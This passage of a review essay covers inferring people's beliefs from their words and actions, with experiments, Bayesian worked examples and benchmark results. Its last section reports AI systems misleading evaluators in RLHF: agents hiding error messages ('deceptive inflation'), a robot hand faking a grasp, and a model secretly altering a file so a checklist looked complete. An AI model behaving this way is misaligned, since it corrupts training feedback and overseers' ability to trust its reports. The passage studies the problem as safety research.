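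A similar gap in perception could arise between a doctor and an AI system that reads scans. The doctor can't see the system's internal measurements, so she can't say which ones matter, but she can sort the scans into worrying and harmless ones and let the system find the pattern. The games did not include the opposite gap, where the person sees something the learner can't, as when a medical record leaves out how grey a patient looked.

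### Choosing examples, and inventing a language

In those games, a demonstration was one replay of an earlier round. A teacher who can choose examples freely might do better. Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers noted in *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words* (2019) that most models of how people learn categories leave out verbal explanations. In *Teaching categories via examples and explanations* (2023), by Moskvichev and his co-authors, people learned to sort drawings of fish into two types. They then wrote an explanation for a student, made a set of labelled examples, or did both.

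The Santa Fe Institute's *Sharing visual categories through language* found that when teachers could produce as much material as they liked, explanations and examples were equally effective, and students did best with both. Teachers who used both also produced more material in total, which may account for some of the benefit. Well-chosen examples were as effective as explanations even though the rules were easy to state, such as "type B fish have their mouths wide open", which favoured explanations.

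People come to such experiments with words for mouths and colours. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) tested whether language would still have an advantage without this head start. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, they trained pairs of small neural networks that had to invent their own code. The teacher network was given the value of each colour and each shape, but not the three objects from which the student network had to pick the best. The teacher could send either ten symbols, from a vocabulary of 80 initially meaningless ones, or two demonstrations, each showing which of three objects it would choose.

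With three colours and three shapes, students did better with demonstrations when the researchers tested them on values that had not come up in training. With four, five or six of each, students did better with messages. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows so quickly. There are 84 ways to choose three objects from nine and 7,140 ways to choose three from 36, while the number of colours and shapes a message might have to describe rises only from 6 to 12.

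The advantage of demonstrations over messages in the easiest version may not apply to people. Three colours and three shapes allow only 3! × 3! = 36 assignments of values, and the networks trained on about 29 of these. Messages worked about as well as demonstrations on those 29 but worse on the rest, which suggests the networks had fitted their code too closely to the training cases. People who already speak a language don't face this problem, and in the shape-collecting game demonstrations had no clear advantage even for the simplest rules.

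Yu and colleagues also varied how much the teacher knew by training it on as little as 5% of the possible assignments. Students who learned from this teacher's demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received its messages still did much better than chance. In one run, the teacher used only two messages, so each must have conveyed something very general about which colours or shapes were good.

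This result may be relevant to belief inference, because real people often know little about a subject. However, the student's score measured how well it chose, not how accurately it understood the teacher. A student that worked out exactly what an ignorant teacher believed, mistakes included, would have scored badly. The result suggests that language is a good way to pass on partial knowledge, but leaves open whether it is also a good way to find out where someone is wrong.

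### Choices or instructions for an AI agent

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared telling with showing, using a language model as the learner. They analysed the results of 267 people who each chose between two lotteries 13 times, seeing the possible prizes and probabilities for each lottery. Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to make similar choices for them, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Their payment could depend on what the agents chose, so they had a reason to write useful prompts.

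The researchers gave a person's first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the person's prompt to another. The copy with the choices predicted 74% of the new choices correctly, and the copy with the prompt predicted 71%. The difference is statistically significant and larger than it looks, because a copy given no information about the person got 65% right. The choices therefore added 9 percentage points and the prompts added 6. If anything, the comparison favored prompts, because Ellis and Huang had excluded six people whose prompts contained no useful information.

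An agent needed only two choices to catch up with a prompt, provided that they came from difficult pairs of lotteries or from pairs designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. Two choices from easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68%. In those pairs one lottery was plainly better, so most people would choose it whatever their attitude to risk.

To find out why people's prompts did worse, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt from each person's 13 choices. A second copy of Claude that read only this prompt was right 73% of the time, about as often as the copy that saw the choices. So a written prompt can convey nearly everything the choices revealed. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did, while people used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude.

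Ellis and Huang conclude that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. This is plausible, but some people may not have known what they preferred until they saw a particular pair of lotteries, and others may not have wanted to spend long on a prompt. People whose prompts were more like Claude's did have a smaller gap between the two agents, but this similarity accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the gap. Writing skill clearly matters at least for models. GPT-5.4 was right 71% of the time when it acted on its own prompts and 74% when it acted on Claude's.

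The results also varied widely between people. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, with ties for the rest. Choices had the greatest advantage for people who departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, which under the theory should not change the person's preference. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four reversals like this in each person's choices. The two agents did about equally well for people with none. With each reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 for the agent with the choices. The first drop may be larger because such preferences take more words to describe.

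Participants were poor judges of whether an agent was more accurate when it learned from their words or from their actions. They had to hand some decisions to one of the two agents, and among those for whom the choice made a difference, only 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most participants (82%) chose an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they acted on their beliefs, but those beliefs were often wrong. A designer should therefore check a system's predictions against a few of a user's real choices before letting the user decide whether it learns from their words or their actions.

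The main results were similar when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, but GPT-5.4 gave less weight to people's prompts. When a person's choices and prompt led to different predictions, a copy of Claude given both followed the prompt 67% of the time, while GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how the two companies train their models, but they did not test this.

This study does not establish that actions are also better evidence of beliefs, for three reasons. First, participants could see the odds, so they had no need to form beliefs about them. Second, an agent can predict choices without separating beliefs from preferences, as with the woman who always keeps an umbrella in her bag. Third, the researchers measured success by later choices between similar lotteries, which favours an agent that has seen earlier ones. People don't always act on the beliefs they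 report, as the experiments on stated beliefs and play showed, so a test against later statements might have favoured the prompts.

### Learning from how people write

People may also want to show a system something longer than a simple lottery choice, such as an email in the style they like. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), first titled *Show, Don't Tell*, presents DITTO, a method that adapts a language model to one person from fewer than ten samples of their writing.

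DITTO first trains the model briefly to imitate the samples. The model then writes its own responses to the same requests, and DITTO treats the person's version as better than all of them. It repeats this as the model improves, and it also treats the responses of later versions of the model as better than those of earlier versions. This produces a ranking:

person's samples ≥ latest model ≥ earlier models ≥ first model

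About 70% of the comparisons used in training compare the person's samples with output from the latest model, 20% compare them with output from earlier versions, and 10% compare outputs from two versions of the model. A few samples can therefore supply as many comparisons as the training needs.

In one study, 16 people edited emails drafted by GPT-4, and DITTO used the finished emails as training samples. When the resulting emails were compared, DITTO's win rate was 27.9 percentage points higher than that of prompts the participants had written themselves and 23.9 points higher than that of a model that only had examples in its prompt. Examples in a prompt therefore beat people's own instructions by only about 4 points, a small difference with so few participants. The study is weaker evidence for showing over telling than the 27.9-point difference suggests, because much of that advantage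 seems to come from the training.

DITTO assumes that the person's samples are at least as good as anything the model writes. This is reasonable for style, but it would be a mistake for beliefs. If Alice's letters to patients contain a false claim about a drug, a model trained on them may learn to repeat the claim, whereas a useful assistant would record that Alice believes it.

Other methods convert the examples into words. In *POPI* (2025), one model reads examples of what a user likes and writes a summary, which a second model follows. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested a simple version of this idea. GPT-4o summarised articles, a user edited the summaries for a particular audience, and the model kept a list of the preferences it inferred from the edits. They compared this with a method that showed the model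 the last five edits without putting the preferences into words.

When GPT-4o also simulated the user, both methods needed only one edit to beat a model that learned nothing. With 30 real people, only the written list led to a significant improvement between the first summary and the last. Gröner and Chiou doubt even this result, because it rests on eight people who all seem to have only deleted sentences. Experiments with simulated users can therefore be a poor guide to which method will work for real ones.

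The lists also left out important details. GPT-4o recorded that a user had shortened a summary significantly, but not how long the two versions were, and its later summaries did not get shorter. Similarly, an observer who summarises someone's actions as "she expects rain" leaves out how strongly she believes it.

Edits have another weakness as evidence. Critics of PRELUDE, the earlier framework that Gröner and Chiou adapted, argue that people who start from a draft settle for something acceptable rather than write what they would most like. Someone who leaves a false sentence in a draft may believe it or may not have bothered to check it, and a system would have to ask them to find out which.

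### When to ask and when to watch

If people can explain a complicated belief, such as when a drug is safe, asking them is likely to work better than studying what they do. But people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can become very accurate without being able to explain how. If one of them has a mistaken idea of what a male chick looks like, an interview may never uncover it, but a record of which chicks they get wrong could.

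Words also need to mean the same thing to the person and the system. The system could check this with little effort by asking the person to apply a word to a few cases. If a doctor and the system agree on which patients count as "high risk", her general statements about them are useful evidence of what she believes. If they don't agree, the system will learn more from what she does with each patient, provided it can observe what she is responding to.

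Some people are better than others at giving instructions. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the gap between choices and prompts was smaller for people who were more patient and more comfortable with AI. A system that relied only on written statements would probably misjudge other people more often. Good questions may help, as GATE's did for people who would otherwise have described their tastes unaided, but someone who can't answer them will still be easier to understand from their actions.

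The number of examples a learner needs depends on what it already knows. Moskvichev's team ran another version of the fish experiment in which teachers could use only ten words or two examples, and words were more reliable. Two examples did not make clear which of a fish's features mattered, and irrelevant features made this harder. Claude, however, learned as much from two lottery choices as from a whole prompt, because it could already predict most people's choices and only had to learn how this person differed. Likewise, an observer who already knows a woman's tastes can learn more from seeing her walk past the noodle shop once.

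Finally, each channel takes effort from someone. In the shape-collecting game with intermediate rules, teachers found it easy to give demonstrations, but learners found it hard to work out the rule from them. When the learner is a machine, most of that work moves from a person to a computer, which makes watching attractive. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that training a model on one person's data needs a lot of that data, risks fitting it too closely and uses much more computing than prompting does. Watching takes no extra effort from the person if they would have acted anyway, as with a doctor's past prescriptions. But some actions are too dangerous to wait for. Bob could find out what Alice believes about Charlie's allergy by seeing whether she lets Charlie take the penicillin, but it is much safer to ask her.

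## Inference from words and actions together

Bob can ask Alice what she believes and also watch what she does. To use both, he needs a rule for combining them, since either can mislead him and they may point to different beliefs. The rule extends inverse planning by one factor:

P(b, g | a, u) ∝ P(a | b, g) × P(u | b, g) × P(b, g)

Here, b is the person's belief, g is her goal, a is her actions and u is her words (for "utterance"). The new factor, P(u | b, g), is the probability that someone with that belief and goal would say what she said.

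### The two boxes again

In the workshop example, a woman who wanted either a key or a hammer walked to the far box, where she knew the hammer was. Her walk raised the probability that she believed the key was also there from 0.5 to 0.73, and the probability that she wanted the hammer from 0.3 to 0.44.

Now suppose the observer asks her where the key is. Whatever she wants, she names the box she believes in with a probability of 0.8 and the other box with a probability of 0.2. The observer multiplies each row of the earlier table by one of these figures:

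| She wants | She believes the key is in | After the walk | If she says "far box" | If she says "near box" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key | the near box | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| the key | the far box | 0.315 | 0.252 | 0.063 |
| the hammer | the near box | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.108 |
| the hammer | the far box | 0.135 | 0.108 | 0.027 |
| Total | | 0.620 | 0.394 | 0.226 |

If she says "It's in the far box", the probability that she believes it is in the far box rises from 0.73 to 0.36 / 0.394, or 0.91. If she says "It's in the near box", that probability falls to 0.09 / 0.226, or 0.40.

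Her answer is also evidence of what she wants, although she hasn't mentioned it. "It's in the near box" raises the probability that she wants the hammer from 0.44 to 0.60, because someone who thinks the key is in the near box has little reason to walk to the far one unless she wants something else. "It's in the far box" lowers it to 0.34. This inference depends on the walk, since if she had spoken before moving, the observer would have learned about her belief but not her goal.

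### When words and actions are not independent

Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that words and actions are independent given the belief and the goal. In other words, if the observer already knew what the woman believed and wanted, seeing where she walked would not help him or her predict what she would say.

Lying does not necessarily break this assumption, because P(u | b, g) can depend on the goal. Suppose the woman and the observer are competing for the key. If she wants the key, she names the wrong box with probability 0.8. If she wants the hammer, she has no reason to lie and is as truthful as before. She walks to the far box and says "It's in the near box". The probability that she believes the key is in the far box is now 0.71 instead of 0.40. The observer can use the same formula, but needs to know that she has a motive to mislead.

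A rehearsed performance does break the assumption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the woman is performing, in which case she will walk to the far box and say the key is there whatever she believes. Her words and her walk then have a common cause other than her belief, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An observer who allows for this should put the probability that she believes what she says at 0.82 instead of 0.91.

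Repetition makes the error much worse. If she says "It's in the far box" ten times, an observer who treats each statement as new evidence will multiply the odds by four each time, reaching more than a million to one that she believes it. An observer who allows for a 10% chance that she is putting on a show will put the probability that she believes it at only 0.65. A sincere person who slips one time in five would give the same answer ten times running only 11% of the time, so such consistency suggests she may be putting on a show.

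People also match their words and actions without meaning to deceive anyone. The weather forecaster who left her umbrella at home after promising sunshine was acting on her earlier words as well as her belief. But people who sincerely state one belief often act on another, as they did in the experiments with games. If the woman consults her memory once when she walks and again when she speaks, she may not have a single belief b to infer.

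An observer who suspects that the woman rehearsed can look for something she could not have prepared, such as her answer to an unexpected question about what else is in the box.

### Connecting sentences to probabilities

The woman could name only two boxes, but people describe beliefs in many ways, such as "it might be in the far box" or "she had no idea it was empty". A system that combines words with actions has to translate such sentences into claims about probabilities. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present LaBToM, a model that does this. They returned to the maze puzzles from their earlier work, where a player looks in boxes for the keys that lead to one of four gems, but this time the player may not know where the keys are and can have false beliefs about them.

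LaBToM first uses a language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, to translate each sentence into epistemic logic, a formal notation for statements about belief and knowledge. "The player believes that box 3 is empty" becomes

believes(player, empty(box 3))

LaBToM counts a player as believing that box 3 is empty if the player gives that a probability of at least 0.75. The thresholds for other words include 0.2 for "might", 0.7 for "likely" and 0.95 for "must". LaBToM counts any true belief as knowledge, so "Alice doesn't know that Charlie is allergic" means that he is allergic and she does not believe it.

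On 125 test sentences, 91% of the translations were correct. When the researchers had the same language model write the probability comparisons directly, only 42% were correct, although that notation can express the same things. They think the first notation works better because its structure is closer to English.

The other half of LaBToM infers the player's goal and beliefs from the player's actions. It represents a belief as three equal shares of probability, spread over the possible arrangements of keys. If there are three possible arrangements, there are ten ways to spread the shares, from all three on one arrangement to one on each. When the player looks in a box, the model eliminates any arrangement that doesn't match the contents.

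The player tends to choose actions with a low expected cost, given that belief:

expected cost of an action = Σ (weight on each arrangement) × (cost of reaching the goal if that arrangement is the true one)

As in the earlier model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost). LaBToM calculates the posterior probability of every combination of goal, starting belief and actual arrangement, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the translated sentence is true. It also assumes that people initially treat each sentence as equally likely to be true or false.

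To test it, the researchers had 42 people watch a player move through mazes and write sentences about what the player believed at that moment and at the start. About 200 other people then rated how likely a selection of these sentences were to be true. The table gives the correlation between their average ratings and each model's:

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
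| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM, if the player always knows where the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| LaBToM, if the player only tries to move closer to the gem | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, best version | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best version | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The second row shows how important it is to allow for false beliefs. Assuming that people's beliefs are true caused no problems in the earlier puzzles, where the assumption was correct.

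One maze shows what the full model adds. The player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty, and turns back towards box 3. At first, both people and LaBToM rated it fairly likely that the player had initially believed box 3 was empty. After the player turned back, both lowered that rating only slightly. The player might have been sure that box 3 was empty, or might only have thought it less promising than box 2.

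GPT-4o and Gemini received pictures or video of the maze, and their best versions also received a written account of the player's moves and people's ratings of four other sentences about the same maze. Even so, GPT-4o gave ratings of 0.8 or more to many sentences that people found unlikely, which suggests it gave too little weight to evidence against a claim. Both models are from 2024, so newer ones may do better. LaBToM also had an advantage, because Ying and colleagues fitted its thresholds and β to the ratings in this experiment. As with the food trucks, the test measures agreement with onlookers, not accuracy about a real player's beliefs.

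The sentences are also claims that onlookers wrote about the player. LaBToM uses the player's actions to judge whether these claims are true, but it does not use the player's own words as further evidence. To do that, it would need P(u | b, g), the probability that a player with a given belief would say a given sentence. The translation step could supply part of this. If the player said "the key must be in box 3", the observer could give more weight to beliefs that assign box 3 a probability of at least 0.95. But thresholds like this one describe how onlookers typically judge such words, and a particular speaker may use the words differently.

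LaBToM would also be slow in a more realistic setting. Even in these small mazes, it had to evaluate up to several thousand combinations of goals, beliefs and arrangements, which could take 20 seconds per action.

### Instructions that narrow down a goal

An earlier experiment did use a character's words, but to infer a goal rather than a belief. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot working together so that the human could collect one of four gems. Half the viewers also saw an instruction the human gave the robot at the start.

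For each gem, the model computes the best joint plan for reaching it. It then identifies the robot's part in that plan, such as unlocking a door, and uses GPT-3 to estimate how probable the human's instruction would be if this were the plan. It multiplies this probability by the probability of the team's actions under the plan.

In one animation, the human asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The human can already reach the green gem, and the red gem is closer to a red door, so the request suggests the yellow gem or the blue one. Only the team's later movements show which. Viewers' estimates over all the animations followed the same pattern. The table gives the average probability they assigned to the true goal:

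| | Before anyone moved | Halfway through | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who saw the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Viewers who saw only the actions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

A random guess among four gems would be correct with probability 0.25. Viewers learned a lot from the instruction immediately, but only actions could resolve their remaining doubt. By the end, viewers who had not seen the instruction had almost caught up with those who had. The model's estimates correlated with viewers' estimates at 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without.

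The researchers wrote the instructions to fit the team's plans, so viewers never saw a lie or a mistake in them. The model also allows only one plan for each goal, so it can safely multiply the likelihood of the words by the likelihood of the actions. Real people may have several ways to reach the same goal. Someone who has decided to go through the blue door will both ask for it to be unlocked and walk towards it, so an observer has to include the plan in the calculation to avoid counting that decision twice.

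### Combining video with a written description

A system may also have to combine different records of the same actions. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 600 questions about simulated people looking for things in their homes, half about beliefs and half about goals. Each question comes with a video and a text describing the home's contents and the person's actions. The questions test whether a system can combine evidence about someone's actions and surroundings. They don't test whether it can combine what people say with what they do, because the text is not the person's own speech.

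The researchers compared people and GPT-4 with their own method, BIP-ALM, which turns the video and text into a single list of facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge". It then compares the two possible answers to each question by how probable each would make the person's actions. A language model trained on simulated household activity supplies these probabilities in place of a planner. These are the percentages of correct answers:

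| | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 76.7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V where there was video) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |

People did best with both text and video because each contained information the other lacked. The text could list what was inside a closed cabinet, while the video showed what the person walked past without picking up. On the questions about beliefs, adding video to the text raised people's accuracy from 91.0% to 97.5%. BIP-ALM's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.3% to 80.3%, perhaps because the system sometimes misreads the video.

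Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4's overall score was no better than guessing, but its errors followed a pattern. In one kind of question, a person who may be looking for wine is about to open the fridge. If she wants wine, she probably thinks there is some inside, whether or not there is. GPT-4 with text got 97% of these questions right when the object was there and 12% when it was not. It seems to have answered based on what was in the fridge instead of what the person believed was in it. This resembles the failure that Suzgun and colleagues found when users stated false beliefs, although here the model had to infer the belief from an action.

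### Choosing what to include in the model

In all the methods described so far, researchers decided in advance what to infer, such as a belief and a goal. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a language model make that choice for each question. The language model extracts what the person said and did from a story, proposes a few possible beliefs and goals, and estimates the conditional probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or includes earlier parts of the story.

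To decide when to stop, it scores each version of its model as

−(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables)

where uncertainty is the entropy of the posterior, and α is a small penalty for complexity. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them, apparently without her noticing, and she begins to arrange them into a bouquet for a customer. AutoToM starts with only the state of the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes, and gives a 50% probability that she thinks they are fresh. The uncertainty at 50% is 0.693, the highest possible for two answers, so it adds her goal and her action. Her action is informative because a florist who wanted a beautiful bouquet would not use roses she knew were damaged.

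AutoToM uses a language model's estimates in an explicit Bayesian calculation. With GPT-4o making the estimates, it answered 75.5% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly, compared with 44.0% when GPT-4o answered directly. On MuMA-ToM, a benchmark about people interacting with each other, the figures were 81.4% and 63.6%.

However, AutoToM stops when it is confident, even if its answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes estimates likelihoods inaccurately or misses a relevant variable. If it underestimates how often people say things they do not believe, for example, AutoToM could settle on a wrong answer.

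### How well newer language models do

Models trained to reason before answering do much better on the standard tests than the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several of them on the classic false-belief test, where someone moves an object while its owner is away and the model has to say where the owner will look for it. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 answered every version correctly, including those about what one character thinks another believes.

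The researchers also wrote new variations to detect models that recognise a familiar story without following it. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The models answered that Adu would look on the chest when he returned, but he would presumably see the flower in its new place as soon as he came in. Every model failed both versions of this story but handled most other variations well. De Haan and colleagues conclude that training models to reason has made them more reliable at finding the right answer but probably hasn't given them a new way to understand minds. The tests were small, and companies have released stronger models since.

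High scores on such tests do not show that a model can do everything the combined formula requires. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) points out that several standard text benchmarks involve a single step and only a few mutually exclusive beliefs. A real person acts many times and revises many connected beliefs. *DialToM* (2026) describes two recent benchmarks on which leading models could often say what a character believed, but were worse at predicting what the character would do as a result.

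That second ability matters because P(a | b, g) is a prediction of what someone with a given belief and goal would do. A language model that is poor at such predictions will draw the wrong conclusions from actions, even if it can state a character's belief when the story makes it obvious. Methods like AutoToM can have the same weakness because they get their likelihoods from a language model.

### One rule for many kinds of evidence

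People reveal beliefs in other ways besides walking and talking. They point, correct a robot's movements, or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues offer a general recipe for this kind of evidence, which they call reward-rational choice. For each kind of behaviour, the designer specifies the options the person was choosing from and what each option stands for in terms of the robot's behaviour. Noisy rationality then gives the probability of choosing option c from a set C if the person's reward function is r:

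P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the robot behaviour that c stands for)

For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone. Switching it off stands for the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it alone stands for the robot finishing what it was doing. The choice suggests the person prefers that the robot stop. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" stands for all routes that stay off the rug, each equally likely.

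Considering what a speaker could have said instead can prevent an overly literal reading. A robot that never moves would obey "do not go into the water", but if the speaker had wanted it to stay still, she would probably have said so. A listener used the same reasoning to interpret the forecaster's "likely".

To learn beliefs from a statement such as "it's in the far box", which does not request any behaviour, a designer would need a different score:

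P(c | b, g, C) ∝ exp(β × score of c for someone with belief b and goal g)

For an action, the score could be the reward the person expects from it, given her belief. For a statement, it could be how well the words would convey her belief to a literal listener, as in the Rational Speech Acts framework. In the workshop example, if the woman wants the key, she walks to one box with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1, so β times the difference between the two scores is log 9, or about 2.2. Her two possible answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so β times the difference between their scores is log 4, or about 1.4.

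As before, the observer can multiply the likelihoods of independent signals, with a separate β for each. A wrong set of options can distort the inference as much as a wrong β. Jeon and colleagues warn that this is a risk whenever the observer has to guess the options. For example, an observer who sees someone leave home without an umbrella may wrongly assume she could have taken one, when she doesn't have one.

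They also point out that the choice of channel can be evidence. A person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct or instruct it, which suggests that stopping it was more suitable. Something similar should hold for beliefs. If the woman tells her assistant where the key is without being asked, she probably thinks the assistant doesn't know.

### Whether to ask or keep watching

A system can use the same likelihoods to predict what it might learn from each channel. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the kind of feedback with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected drop in the system's uncertainty. In their simulations of reward learning, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the robot had little information. Later, asking a person to compare two options was better for refining the estimate. They note that a designer can also account for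 drawbacks, such as the time feedback takes from the person.

But information is only useful to an assistant if it could change what the assistant does. The value of a question is

Σ P(u) × (expected payoff of the best decision after answer u) − (expected payoff of the best decision now) − (cost of asking)

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

Suppose somebody has reorganised the workshop and moved the key to the near box. If the woman still believes the key is in the far box, she has not heard about the changes, and a five-minute tour would save her ten minutes of searching. If she believes it is in the near box, she has heard, and the tour would waste five minutes. An assistant that has just seen her walk to the far box puts the probability that she needs the tour at 0.726, so offering it now would save an average of 0.726 × 10 − 5 = 2.26 minutes.

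The assistant could first ask her where the key is. Or it could wait until she has opened the far box and found only the hammer, then watch whether she goes on to the near box. As before, she will go on nine times in ten if she wants the key and one time in ten if she wants the hammer.

| What the assistant learns | Chance of this | Probability that she believed the key was in the far box | Best decision |
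|---|---|---|---|
| She says "far box" | 64% | 0.91 | Offer the tour |
| She says "near box" | 36% | 0.40 | Don't offer it |
| She goes on to the near box | 55% | 0.87 | Offer the tour |
| She does not go on | 45% | 0.55 | Offer the tour |

If the assistant asks, it will avoid some wasted tours, and the average saving rises by 0.37 minutes to 2.63 minutes. The assistant should therefore ask the question, provided that doing so takes less than about 22 seconds of the woman's time. Watching her next move doesn't help with this decision, because the assistant should offer the tour whatever she does.

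Watching would still look useful if measured by information gain, because it would reduce the assistant's uncertainty by an expected 0.09 bits or so, compared with 0.22 bits for asking. The two measures can also give different results for questions. If the tour took only three minutes, it would be worth offering even to someone who said "near box". Her answer would be just as informative as before, but the assistant would have no reason to ask for it.

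The value of a question also depends on how reliable the answer is. If the woman correctly reported which box she believed held the key only 60% of the time, the answer "near box" would still leave a probability of 0.64 that she believed the key was in the far box. The assistant would offer the five-minute tour anyway, so it should not ask.

These calculations cover only the value of the next observation, so an assistant that relies on them may stop gathering evidence too early. A single observation may be worth nothing by itself even when several together would change the decision. The figures also depend on the assistant's model of how the woman speaks and acts. If the assistant is too sure of how to interpret her walk, it will underestimate the value of asking her and may never get the answer that would have corrected it.

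## Using inferred beliefs in AI training, and the dangers of inferring them

If an assistant misjudges where a woman thinks her key is, it wastes a few minutes of her time. Such mistakes matter more when the person is an evaluator, whose judgements developers use to train an AI system. If the evaluator has a false belief and nobody notices, it can change how the system behaves for everyone who uses it.

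In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators typically look at two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the system to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. The standard method assumes noisy rationality. If G(s) is the return of a sequence of events s, meaning its total reward by the evaluator's standards, then

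P(she prefers s to s′) = σ(β × (G(s) − G(s′)))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any difference into a probability. With enough choices, developers could work out how much better or worse each sequence is than every other. But this only works if the evaluator knows which events she is judging.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. Developers who take such feedback at face value wrongly assume that the evaluators knew where the hand was, just as Bob assumed that Alice knew about the allergy. They must then conclude that the evaluators like the hand to be in front of the ball without holding it.

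### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Evaluators often judge work they can't fully see. For example, a ChatGPT user may give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages the model used to write it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns in such cases.

They suppose that an evaluator sees observations o and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability she gives to each sequence of events that might have produced them. She then chooses between examples according to the return she expects under that belief. If the same events always look the same to her, standard RLHF learns

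G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

where o is what she sees when s happens, and the sum runs over every sequence s′ that she thinks may have happened. Training therefore rewards the system for how good its behaviour looks to her.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software by typing commands, and it can make the computer discard error messages. An evaluator who sees no error can't tell whether the agent left the computer alone or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the computer alone is worth 0 to her, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because she will have to find out for herself what went wrong. If she sees no error and thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent did nothing, the hidden failure looks worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

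With β = 1, she will prefer the hidden failure to a visible one 98% of the time. If she knew what had happened, she would prefer it only 27% of the time. More suspicion would make her prefer it less often, but hiding the error would still be rewarded unless she thought there was more than an 83% chance that a log without errors concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues define two errors an evaluator can make about a sequence of events:

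- overestimation error = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The hidden failure has an overestimation error of −1.2 − (−6) = 4.8. They call it deceptive inflation when a system increases this kind of error to look better than it is. A system can also give up something of real value to keep evaluators from underestimating it, which they call overjustification. For instance, it might fill its output with long logs to show that it did the work. They prove that a system produced by RLHF must do at least one of the two if it is worse than the best possible system and the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

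An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system tends to behave would not cause this problem. Even if she saw nothing, she could give correct feedback by working out how well the system does on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

Language models have behaved similarly in experiments. According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Denison and colleagues (2024) observed a model that altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that the evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that models could mislead people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

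### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, proposes solving this problem by interpreting an evaluator's feedback in light of what she believed the AI did. If she praises a clip because she believes the hand has grasped the ball, then she likes grasping, and developers should reward grasping. To do this, they need to know what she believed.

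Lang and Forré think it is unrealistic to expect people to have a probability for every possible sequence of events. They represent a belief as a list of features instead, such as "the hand is gripping the ball", with a number for how strongly the evaluator believes each one is present. Their model has three parts:

- λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present in a trajectory ξ, which is everything that happened.
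- ε(o) lists how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present after seeing o.
- R lists how much she values each feature.

The true return and her feedback are then

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

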